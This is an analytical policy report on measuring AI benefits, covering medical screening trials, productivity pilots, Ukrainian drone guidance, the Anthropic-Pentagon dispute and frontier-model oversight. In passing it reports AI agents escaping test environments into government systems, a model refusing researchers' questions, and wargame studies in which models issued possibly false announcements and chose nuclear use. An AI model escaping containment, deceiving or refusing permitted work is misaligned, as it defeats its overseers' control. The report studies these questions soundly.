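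Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of cancers that appear between screening rounds. In later results from the trial, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was no worse on this measure, so the lower number is encouraging but doesn't prove that the software improves screening. The trial also doesn't show whether fewer women die.

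That is still much stronger evidence than a count of users. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, says AI assists with a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. A health minister would also need to know how many patients got a correct diagnosis sooner and how many had needless follow-up tests.

In late 2024, the Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general assistant that puts a language model inside office programs such as Word and Outlook. Over the three-month trial, they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no control group, and people are poor judges of how long a task would otherwise have taken.

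The Department for Business and Trade ran its own pilot of Copilot with 1,000 licences and watched some staff at work. Staff with Copilot wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

Better British evidence may follow. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledges that research does not yet clearly answer many questions that matter most for policy. AISI has since described a pilot study of common work tasks, aimed at a representative sample of British workers, in *AI and the future of work*. Influence's *June AI policy update* (2026) reports that the Treasury and DSIT have launched an AI Economics Institute to study AI's effects on productivity and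 jobs.

### From time saved to output

The most common error is to count saved time as output. Suppose a ministry has 10,000 officials who each cost £60,000 a year, and an AI tool saves each of them 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. A consultant could report a yearly saving of £35 million. But the ministry's budget hasn't fallen, and the public gains only if officials decide more cases, make fewer mistakes or shorten a queue. An evaluation should measure those things before and after the tool is introduced, and preferably compare the results with those of an office that didn't get it.

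A large gain on one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in making a program. People still have to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade others to use it, and these steps can hold up the extra code. Applying a coding gain measured in an experiment directly to the whole software industry would therefore overstate the benefit several times over.

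Data on profits show a similar pattern but are less reliable. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are self-reported, and McKinsey sells advice on AI. AI could also benefit the public without raising profits, because competition can pass savings on to customers as lower prices. But the survey doesn't support the idea that wider use quickly raises output.

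Government forecasts can contain the same error in a milder form. DSIT values its plan to train 10 million workers in AI at over £7.5 billion a year by assuming that training raises average output, about £77,000 per worker, by 1%. Its evidence of progress is that people have completed about a million courses, but course completions don't measure how many people learned something or whether they now produce more.

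Growth estimates can also understate the benefits of AI. Finding a cancer two years earlier would hardly change GDP, although earlier detection may be a health ministry's main reason to buy the software. Officials should list health gains separately from the growth figure, in lives saved or years of healthy life.

### Misusing the totals

A second error is to credit specialised AI with the benefits of all AI. The OECD's exposure scores measure what language models can speed up, and its 30% saving comes from experiments with tasks such as coding and customer service. The £400 billion is therefore mostly an estimate for general-purpose AI. A minister who cites it in support of scan readers and factory inspection, while proposing to restrict general models, is counting gains from the systems the policy would restrict. A ministry would need a separate estimate to judge whether specialised tools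 alone could yield similar gains. It can build one from many results like that of the Swedish trial, which supports a claim about breast screening, though the total will probably look disappointing beside £400 billion.

The third error is ignoring slow adoption. The committee's calculation spreads growth evenly, so £38 billion arrives in the first year. Under DSIT's adoption curve, corrected to count only new users, the same high scenario gives about £10 billion in the first year and still ends near £400 billion. If the Treasury planned spending on the committee's figures, it would be short of money for most of the decade. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, expects AI to raise productivity growth by up to 0.8 percentage points within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But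 Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025).

The current level of AI use in Britain is also uncertain. The OECD team had no comparable British survey, so it estimated AI use from the country's digital infrastructure, skills and mix of industries. Adoption also depends on factors that an AI policy may not address. In *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), IMF staff list five conditions for the gains: infrastructure, financing, regulation, skills and openness to trade.

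### Whether safeguards raise adoption

Britain must spread AI through its economy to get the benefits, and the committee argues that safety rules would help it do so. People and firms won't use AI they don't trust, and agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems have damaged that trust. According to the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), the committee expects effective protections to give businesses, especially small ones, more confidence to adopt AI. On this view, rules that close the ten gaps the committee identified in British safeguards would add to growth.

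The argument holds only if safeguards make people trust AI more and greater trust makes them use it more. The committee opens its case by asserting that AI's benefits depend on trust, but cites no evidence at that point. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that making developers more transparent can advance public trust. Their evidence shows that the companies are secretive and the public uneasy. They cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey didn't test whether new rules would change anyone's mind.

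Some evidence counts against the second claim, at least for companies. When the Office for National Statistics asked British firms in 2023 what kept them from using AI, the most common answers were difficulty finding a use for it (39%), cost (21%) and lack of skills (16%). Large companies in McKinsey's survey expanded their use of agents quickly even though the United States had no comprehensive AI safety law. Small firms may be more cautious because they have no lawyers or security staff to check a supplier's claims, so the committee's emphasis on them makes sense.

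Comparing countries doesn't settle whether regulation slows AI adoption. In the OECD's figures, the United States, Canada and Britain have the highest adoption, while France and Italy, which are under the EU's AI Act, have lower adoption. But Germany is under the same Act, and the OECD projects that its adoption will keep pace with the leaders. The Act is also too recent to explain much of the difference, which probably has more to do with each country's industries and skills.

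The type of safeguard matters too. A clinic deciding whether to buy a scan reader wants to know that the medical regulator has approved it and who pays if it misses a tumour. The clinic would learn little about either from rules on how a frontier company contains its agents during training. Those rules might still protect adoption by preventing a disaster that turned the public against AI in general. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany sped up the closure of its own nuclear plants. This seems the best version of the committee's argument for frontier rules, but the benefit is an avoided loss, and nobody can estimate its size from today's adoption figures.

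A government could test the more ordinary version cheaply. It could offer similar small firms the same AI tool, give half of them an independent safety certificate and a clear promise of compensation, and compare how many in each group still used the tool a year later. Even a small difference would matter. In the OECD's slow scenario, British adoption rises by 25 percentage points in ten years, to 30%. If safeguards raised it to 35%, the gain would be a fifth larger, adding about £24 billion to the £120 billion at the low end of the committee's range. Rules that deterred firms and cut adoption by five points would cost about the same.

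## Estimating military benefits and deciding which rules bind the armed forces

The growth figures leave out most of what a defence ministry wants from AI, such as targets hit, soldiers kept out of danger and attacks stopped. Armed forces keep much of the evidence on these secret. Public claims often come from companies selling a product or from a government at war, so an official has to find out who counted the results and what they included.

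Military AI has three main uses, which rely on different kinds of model.

| Use | Usual kind of AI | What to measure | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised autonomy: guidance, sensing, maintenance | Small models built for one task | Drones used per target destroyed, false detections, days a vehicle is fit for use | Interviews and makers' demonstrations |
| Decision support: analysing a situation and choosing what to do | Increasingly general-purpose models | Quality of decisions in exercises, as well as speed | Almost none |
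| Cyber operations: defending networks and attacking an enemy's | Frontier models | Serious flaws repaired, attacks stopped | Users' own counts for defence, very little for attack |

The benefits of military AI are easier to check in maintenance than in sensing and guidance, where the best data come from combat. If software predicts which engine part will fail, a ministry can compare how many days its vehicles are fit for use with and without the software.

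### Drone hit rates in Ukraine

The most quoted figure for military AI comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which CSIS, a Washington think tank, published in March 2025. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote it, is a former adviser to Kyiv, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*.

The paper mainly concerns small drones that a pilot steers by live video. Russian jammers often protect a radius of 200–300 metres around a valuable target, so the pilot loses contact with the drone in its last seconds of flight. With automated terminal guidance, the pilot finds the target and locks on from outside that radius, and software on the drone flies the final approach. CSIS reports that this raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%.

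The average number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate, so an army needs 5 to 10 drones per hit at a success rate of 10–20% and about 1.3 at 70–80%. Bondar gives similar numbers, with one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She also says that strikes become three to four times more likely to succeed, which is true only if the starting rate is 20%. If it is 10%, they become seven or eight times more likely to succeed.

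Several people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone companies told CSIS that these rates were correct. Their agreement is some evidence, but some of them sell the equipment, and nobody has published the strike records. The gain is also smaller for highly skilled pilots than for the average pilot used in the comparison. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, so they need only two or three drones per hit, and the software multiplies their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7.

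A hit may also damage a tank without destroying it. The software brings a drone within what operators call a "reasonable radius", whereas a pilot with a good signal can aim for thin armour. The hit rate also depends on which drones are counted. If the 75% applies only to drones that have locked on, and a third are lost before that point, the hit rate for all drones launched is 50%, or two drones per hit.

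These details affect the cost. Suppose a basic drone costs $500 and the guidance module adds $100, the top of the range one Ukrainian maker gave CSIS. An army wants 100 hits:

| Case | Success rate | Drones needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot, no module | 15% | 667 | $333,000 |
| Skilled pilot, no module | 40% | 250 | $125,000 |
| Module, a third of drones lost before lock-on | 50% | 200 | $120,000 |
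| Module, as reported | 75% | 133 | $80,000 |

On the cautious assumption, the module saves almost nothing compared with a skilled pilot. Its main value is that an army can do without skilled pilots, because people can learn to use the automated functions in half an hour to a day. The shorter training may matter more than the hit rate to a country short of soldiers.

The software's performance against moving vehicles is uncertain. Makers told CSIS that their systems could hit vehicles travelling at 64 or even 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that the drones could not yet hit moving trucks. The figures are also nearly two years old, and both armies have had time to adapt. Russian forces use decoys and camouflage, so Ukrainian engineers must keep retraining their models.

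Totals based on the hit rate also need checking. In 2024, Ukraine ordered 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of its 2025 purchases, and described this as "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". But two million manually flown drones with a 15% success rate would make 300,000 hits. If half of them had guidance and a 75% success rate, the total would be 900,000, three times as many.

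Terminal guidance probably helps enough to justify buying it. Until an army publishes a proper trial, a planner would be safer assuming that it doubles or triples the hits per drone than that it multiplies them by five. In a simple trial, the army would fit the module to a random half of the drones sent to each unit and record what happens to every drone from launch.

None of this needs frontier AI. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reported only limited use of more advanced AI in Ukraine's new drones. Some of Ukraine's most valuable strikes used even less automation. CSIS says the long-range Lyutyi drone was reportedly responsible for up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, although operators mostly steered the final approach by hand.

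### Decision support and cyber operations

Maven Smart System, a prominent decision-support tool made by the American company Palantir, helps commanders analyse a battlefield and identify targets. It grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The US military and NATO already use it. Poland signed a five-year deal for it on 27 November 2026, at an estimated cost of $300 million, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Poland's defence minister said that no European company could offer the same capabilities and that Poland would keep all the servers and data.

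Neither statement shows whether officers make better decisions with the software. A ministry could test this by giving two teams the same exercise, letting one use the software, and asking outside officers to judge the plans without knowing which team wrote them. The judges should count mistakes as well as time saved, because a quick but wrong decision can be worse than a slow one.

More figures are available for cyber defence, though not the most useful ones. On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that approved US public-sector teams could now use Anthropic's cyber security model, Claude Mythos 5.2, through a government cloud service. Some organisations in an earlier pilot reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws in four months. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, said one analyst with a Mythos model reviewed eight working systems in 12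 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

The organisations counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been repaired. Listing a flaw doesn't reduce the danger if nobody repairs it, and may increase the danger if the list leaks. Anthropic expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises managers to set aside more staff for it. A ministry should therefore measure how many serious flaws are repaired and how quickly.

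### How general models entered defence

In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop military uses of their models. In an AI strategy released in January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force.

Budgets give only a rough idea of how much money goes to each kind of AI. For the 2026 financial year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, most of it for uncrewed vehicles, including the vehicles themselves. The four contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million, so general models accounted for a small part of visible spending. Congress hasn't settled its spending totals for 2027, and a senior Democrat expects a defence budget closer to $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *Amentum Wins $5.2 Billion ICBM Engineering Contract*. Britain's 2025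 Strategic Defence Review promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons.

Defence ministries don't control the general models they rent. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court's account, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this, and Anthropic refused.

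On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) says the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. In March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. In a separate matter in June, the government forced the suspension of Anthropic's most advanced models.

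The Pentagon argues that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a private supplier shouldn't decide which military operations are acceptable. It also fears that a model could refuse to work during an operation and cost lives. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use.

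Anthropic replies that both prohibited uses are unsafe and that the government punished it for saying so publicly. Rita Lin, a judge in California, largely agreed on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make the company supply its technology, which would have treated it as essential to national security, days before he called it a risk.

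But the Pentagon had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld that exclusion by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

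Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials support it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They warn that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban, and that the ruling could cut off the government's access to advanced AI while it competes with China. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed a rehearing on 18 November. The court had not decided two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while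 other agencies may use Anthropic's products.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for choosing another supplier, since an army needs to know in advance what its software will refuse to do, but a much weaker case for labelling Anthropic a security risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". If so, the Pentagon can accept limits much like Anthropic's, at least in writing.

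Whichever side other governments favour in the dispute, they can learn from it that a supplier's terms are a poor substitute for law. A ministry can escape the terms by changing supplier, and a company can loosen them to win a contract. If a legislature doesn't want its army to use AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous killing, it has to ban these uses in a law that binds every supplier.

### Mistakes, weak review and escalation

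Military AI can repeat a mistake very quickly. CSIS describes a Ukrainian targeting system that recognises infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans. For now, a pilot usually confirms the target, but the system's maker is working towards drones that can find and attack targets on their own. If such software mistook a civilian vehicle for a military one in 1% of attacks, a force that sent out 10,000 drones would make 100 such mistakes. A force that sent out a million would make 10,000, perhaps before anyone noticed the pattern.

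Governments usually say that a person will approve each strike. This protects civilians only if the person has the time and information to disagree. An officer who must review 200 suggested targets in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each. A ministry can test its reviewers by mixing in suggestions it knows are wrong and counting how many they reject. If they approve nearly all of the wrong suggestions, their review gives civilians little protection.

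Escalation is a particular worry with decision support. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention, which could be false, and then secretly chose an action. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game sometimes replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

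Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

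In 95% of the study's games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. A minister may hear this wrongly reported as "AI chose nuclear war in 95% of games". The percentages for actual nuclear use are based on only 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides when a model played itself. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of GPT-5.2's change. The models were also trying to win a game against another model, whereas an army would more likely ask a model for advice.

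Models gave less aggressive answers in a much larger test. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on many versions of 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

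Repetition explains part of the gap between the studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games that long. His models used them at least twice as often, so other differences must explain the rest, such as the choice of models, the hostile opponent and the pressure to win. Language could also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

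The models' inconsistency may be the more useful finding for a ministry buying decision support. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and in the crisis scenarios a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an officer who asked only once would not see. The test can't show whether the models are more reckless than people, because it had no human experts for comparison and a multiple-choice question is much simpler than a real crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that no method can currently verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

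### Whether civil AI law should cover defence

Civil AI law usually excludes defence. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act exempts only systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a company runs them. If a company sells the same target-recognition software to an army and a police force, the Act can apply to the police version. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU still has duties under the Act if an army is among its customers. But if a defence ministry trained a frontier model only for its own use, the Act would not apply, however capable the model was.

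Research has a similar gap. The World Internet Conference left military uses out of its assessment of how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, although it called those uses an important part of AI safety.

The case for excluding defence from civil AI law is fairly strong for weapons. Civil law often requires companies to publish how a system works and where it fails, which would help an enemy. Product safety rules are also a poor fit for weapons, which are designed to cause harm. Armed forces must already follow the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and many states must check that a new weapon is lawful before using it. A civil regulator would add little to these checks and might not understand the weapons it inspected.

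The case for excluding the armed forces is much weaker for frontier models. The laws of war govern how an army fights and weren't written to stop a model escaping from a data centre during training. The danger of an escape also doesn't depend on who owns the data centre. An exclusion could undermine a policy of restricting frontier AI. If a government stopped companies from training the most capable models but exempted its armed forces, the most dangerous work would move to the organisation that outsiders can inspect least. A company could also set up a defence subsidiary and continue training these models there.

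Three kinds of oversight could fill the gap, and internal review is the most common. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as reissued in 2023, required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Internal reviewers have the right clearances and understand the weapons, but they answer to the people who want to use them. A minister can also change the rules without a vote, as Hegseth did when he ordered that "any lawful use" be put into contracts.

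Parliamentary oversight is more independent but depends on access to information. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, although the prime minister can block publication of parts of its reports. The Commons Defence Committee has no comparable legal right of access. In the United States, Defense Daily reports that Trump told federal contractors in late November to notify the White House of requests from Congress about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests. This may make it harder for members of Congress to get candid answers from AI suppliers.

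A security-cleared inspector would have legal access to secret systems and report to someone outside the ministry. Britain already does this for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, checks how the intelligence agencies use their powers. The Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which oversees the navy's submarine reactors, is a weaker model because it is part of the Ministry of Defence. An AI inspector would need engineers as well as judges, and engineers would be hard to recruit on government pay.

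The rules for a military AI system should depend on how dangerous it is rather than on who owns it. A drone's guidance software can stay outside civil AI law, with internal review and published testing standards. Decision-support software needs the same review and standards, plus repeated tests for consistency, and a parliamentary committee should have enough access to ask how often officers overrule it. Any model capable enough to raise fears that people could lose control of it should meet the same testing and containment rules whether a company or an army trains it. An inspector with security clearance should check the military models. The law would have to define these models by what they can do, because a definition based on purpose would let the defence ministry exempt its own models by declaring their purpose military.

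## Checking how much of the benefit specialised AI can deliver alone

Drone guidance needs only a small specialised model, while the best cyber tools run on frontier models. Civil benefits divide in much the same way, and a government that wants to restrict the frontier needs to know where each one falls. For every promised benefit, an official can ask what is the least capable kind of AI that would deliver it:

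1. a specialised model, such as the mammogram reader
2. a general-purpose model that already exists, such as the one behind the patients' chatbot
3. a general-purpose model more capable than any now available.

If frontier development stopped tomorrow, the country would lose only the benefits that need a more capable model. Companies could keep running their existing general models, and engineers could keep building specialised ones. Even the lost benefits might only be delayed if the halt eventually ended. Scher and colleagues designed their draft treaty along these lines, and they accept that it would mean giving up useful capabilities, possibly for decades.

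This reasoning applies only to a halt to further development. A government that took today's frontier models off the market would also lose everything those models do now. A blunt limit on training can also restrict large specialised models, as the treaty's limit would restrict Evo 2. Existing models will lack information about next year's drugs or tax rules unless somebody connects them to current sources or trains them a little further, so a halt would have to permit such updates.

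### Where specialised AI is enough

The clearest case is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and drug researchers want to know the shape because it largely determines what the protein does. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Calpha*, asked four general chat models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22 across models and protein sets, while randomly generated chains scored 0.14 to 0.15. ESMFold, a specialised model from 2023, scored 0.75 to 0.90 on the same proteins.

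The test is a little unfair, because a chat model with tools could run ESMFold. But the ability would still come from the specialised model, and halting frontier AI development wouldn't remove it.

Weather forecasters already use specialised AI every day. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, began running its own AI model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. According to the centre, the AI model is up to 20% better on some measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It still starts from the physics-based system's estimate of current atmospheric conditions, but neither system needs a language model.

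The software in the Swedish breast-screening trial had an even smaller job, giving each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Diagnosing a scan from scratch is harder for general models. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of 50 difficult cases, radiologists got 83% right and GPT-5, the best AI model, got 30%. Gemini 3.0 Pro later reached 51%, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. A newer version with 200 cases also accounts for a model's confidence in its answer. The Decoder reports that radiologists scored 989 out of 2,000 points on it and the best of 16 models scored 758. General models are therefore catching up with radiologists, but these tests don't compare them with specialised software.

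Very small models can also do well at fixed office tasks. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters sorted patients' requests more accurately than two much larger language models, one of them medical. The small model had an advantage because it was the only one trained on the hospital's own data, but a real hospital could also train a small model on its data.

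All these tasks have a defined input, a defined kind of answer and a way to check whether the answer was right. In their July preprint on policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) think this is why specialised AI is easier to trust. To build a narrow tool, a developer must decide in advance what a correct answer is and collect labelled examples. The police can then learn the tool's error rate and compare it across ethnic or age groups. They can also vary the inputs to see what drives the result, and say where the tool's part in a decision ends and the officer's begins.

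There is no single correct summary of a witness statement, and a fluent one from a general model can leave out an important detail. An officer can check the summary only by reading the statement, which is the work the model was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore advise agencies to prefer a narrow tool wherever one is viable and to record the reason when it isn't. They also want police forces to pause operational use of general models until somebody has tested them on specific police tasks. They concede that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the data don't exist, the task is too new or the cost is too high.

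Relins and Birks's argument is strongest for open-ended writing. If a police force used a general model to sort calls into five categories, it could measure the model's errors on a few thousand past calls, much as it would for a narrow tool. Relins and Birks would still class the system as general-purpose, partly because a new version may behave differently. That seems a reason to test each new version, but not to rule out the model. They also acknowledge that narrow tools have gone wrong in criminal justice.

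### Where it falls short

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard working in plain English. The contest's markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its answers.

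In software too, older specialised tools could complete a line of code or search for known kinds of mistake, but general models write and repair whole programs. Frontier models also found the 129,000 flaws in Anthropic's pilot, by the users' own count.

The results in biology are less clear. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report by the developers of a very large general model, compares that model with a specialised biology model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78 at predicting protein fluorescence, while the specialised model scored less than 3. On a test of protein function, they scored 73 and 20 respectively. A score below 3 suggests that the specialised model had hardly learned the task, so it was a weak baseline. Designing proteins is harder than recognising them. In *VibeProteinBench* (2026), pass rates fell sharply when models had to alter or invent a protein.

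General models may be more useful in biology as operators of specialised tools. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) tested agents that use general models to run Rosetta, an established protein-design program. No method was best overall, and the specialised AI models cost almost nothing to run compared with the agents.

The most disputed case is answering doctors' clinical questions. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 American doctors to compare answers without knowing which system had written them. The specialised tool was OpenEvidence, a language model trained on medical literature. On accuracy, its share of wins was 25 percentage points higher than its share of losses. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won. However,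 OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it contacted completed it.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) explains that researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had found the opposite a few weeks earlier. General models beat OpenEvidence and a rival product on standard tests and on 100 real questions that doctors graded. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws and an undisclosed conflict of interest, but the researchers stand by their study. According to Feng and colleagues, the NYU questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT, whereas their own came from OpenEvidence. So in each study, the winner was the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions. Neither study measured whether patients did better.

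Both results could be true, but for different kinds of question. Adam Rodman, a doctor whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. *PsychiatryBench* found a similar division. MedGemma, a medical model, was better than nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders, but scored 82% on treatment plans, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

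Many specialised medical products also start from a general model. MedGemma, for example, is a medical version of Google's Gemma 3. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical language models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on models that were by then outdated. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1% on photographs of wounds, ahead of the medical models, and MedGemma did no better than plain Gemma 3. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns against concluding from such results that medical training is useless, since the models also differ in age and size. Even so, a health ministry that buys a "medical AI" may be buying an older general model with extra training.

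General models are cheaper to set up when there are many small tasks. Each narrow tool needs its own data and engineers, whereas a general model can take on a new task for little more than the cost of writing instructions. But narrow tools are cheaper to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of the smallest MedGemma.

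Suppose a narrow tool costs £300,000 to build and 0.01p per case to run, while a general model costs £10,000 to set up and 5p per case. The narrow tool becomes cheaper overall after about 5.8 million cases. A national health service might reach that number with one common task, but a town council would not.

### Sorting ten benefits

The table below sorts ten benefits that governments often cite. It assumes that people keep checking what general models produce, as they mostly do now.

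| Promised benefit | Least capable AI that would do | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding breast cancer earlier | Specialised | One score per scan, tested in a large trial | AusDoc |
| Faster drug research | Specialised | Specialised models predict protein structures far better | Liu and colleagues |
| Better weather warnings | Specialised | AI forecasts are already in daily use | ECMWF |
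| Drones that resist jamming | Specialised | Small onboard models fly the final approach | CSIS |
| Less paperwork for officials | Existing general | The writing is too varied for narrow tools | Department for Business and Trade |
| Faster software development | Existing general | Coding activity has already risen | Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Safer government networks | Existing general | Current models find many flaws | unwire.hk |
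| Quick answers to doctors' questions | Existing general | Doctors already use language models for this | Feng and colleagues |
| Public services that largely run themselves | More capable | Savings shrink if staff must redo the work to check it | Relins and Birks |
| Research that AI does by itself, speeding up growth | More capable | Nobody has measured such an effect | *Contra Acemoglu on AI* |

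The row on public services is the least certain. Relins and Birks cite a British government review that put the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year, with AI as a central part. Some of those savings need only ordinary software, such as online forms.

The split also depends on how strictly an official applies the test:

| Assumption | Specialised | Existing general | More capable |
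|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table above | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Accept the supplier's label for OpenEvidence | 5 | 3 | 2 |
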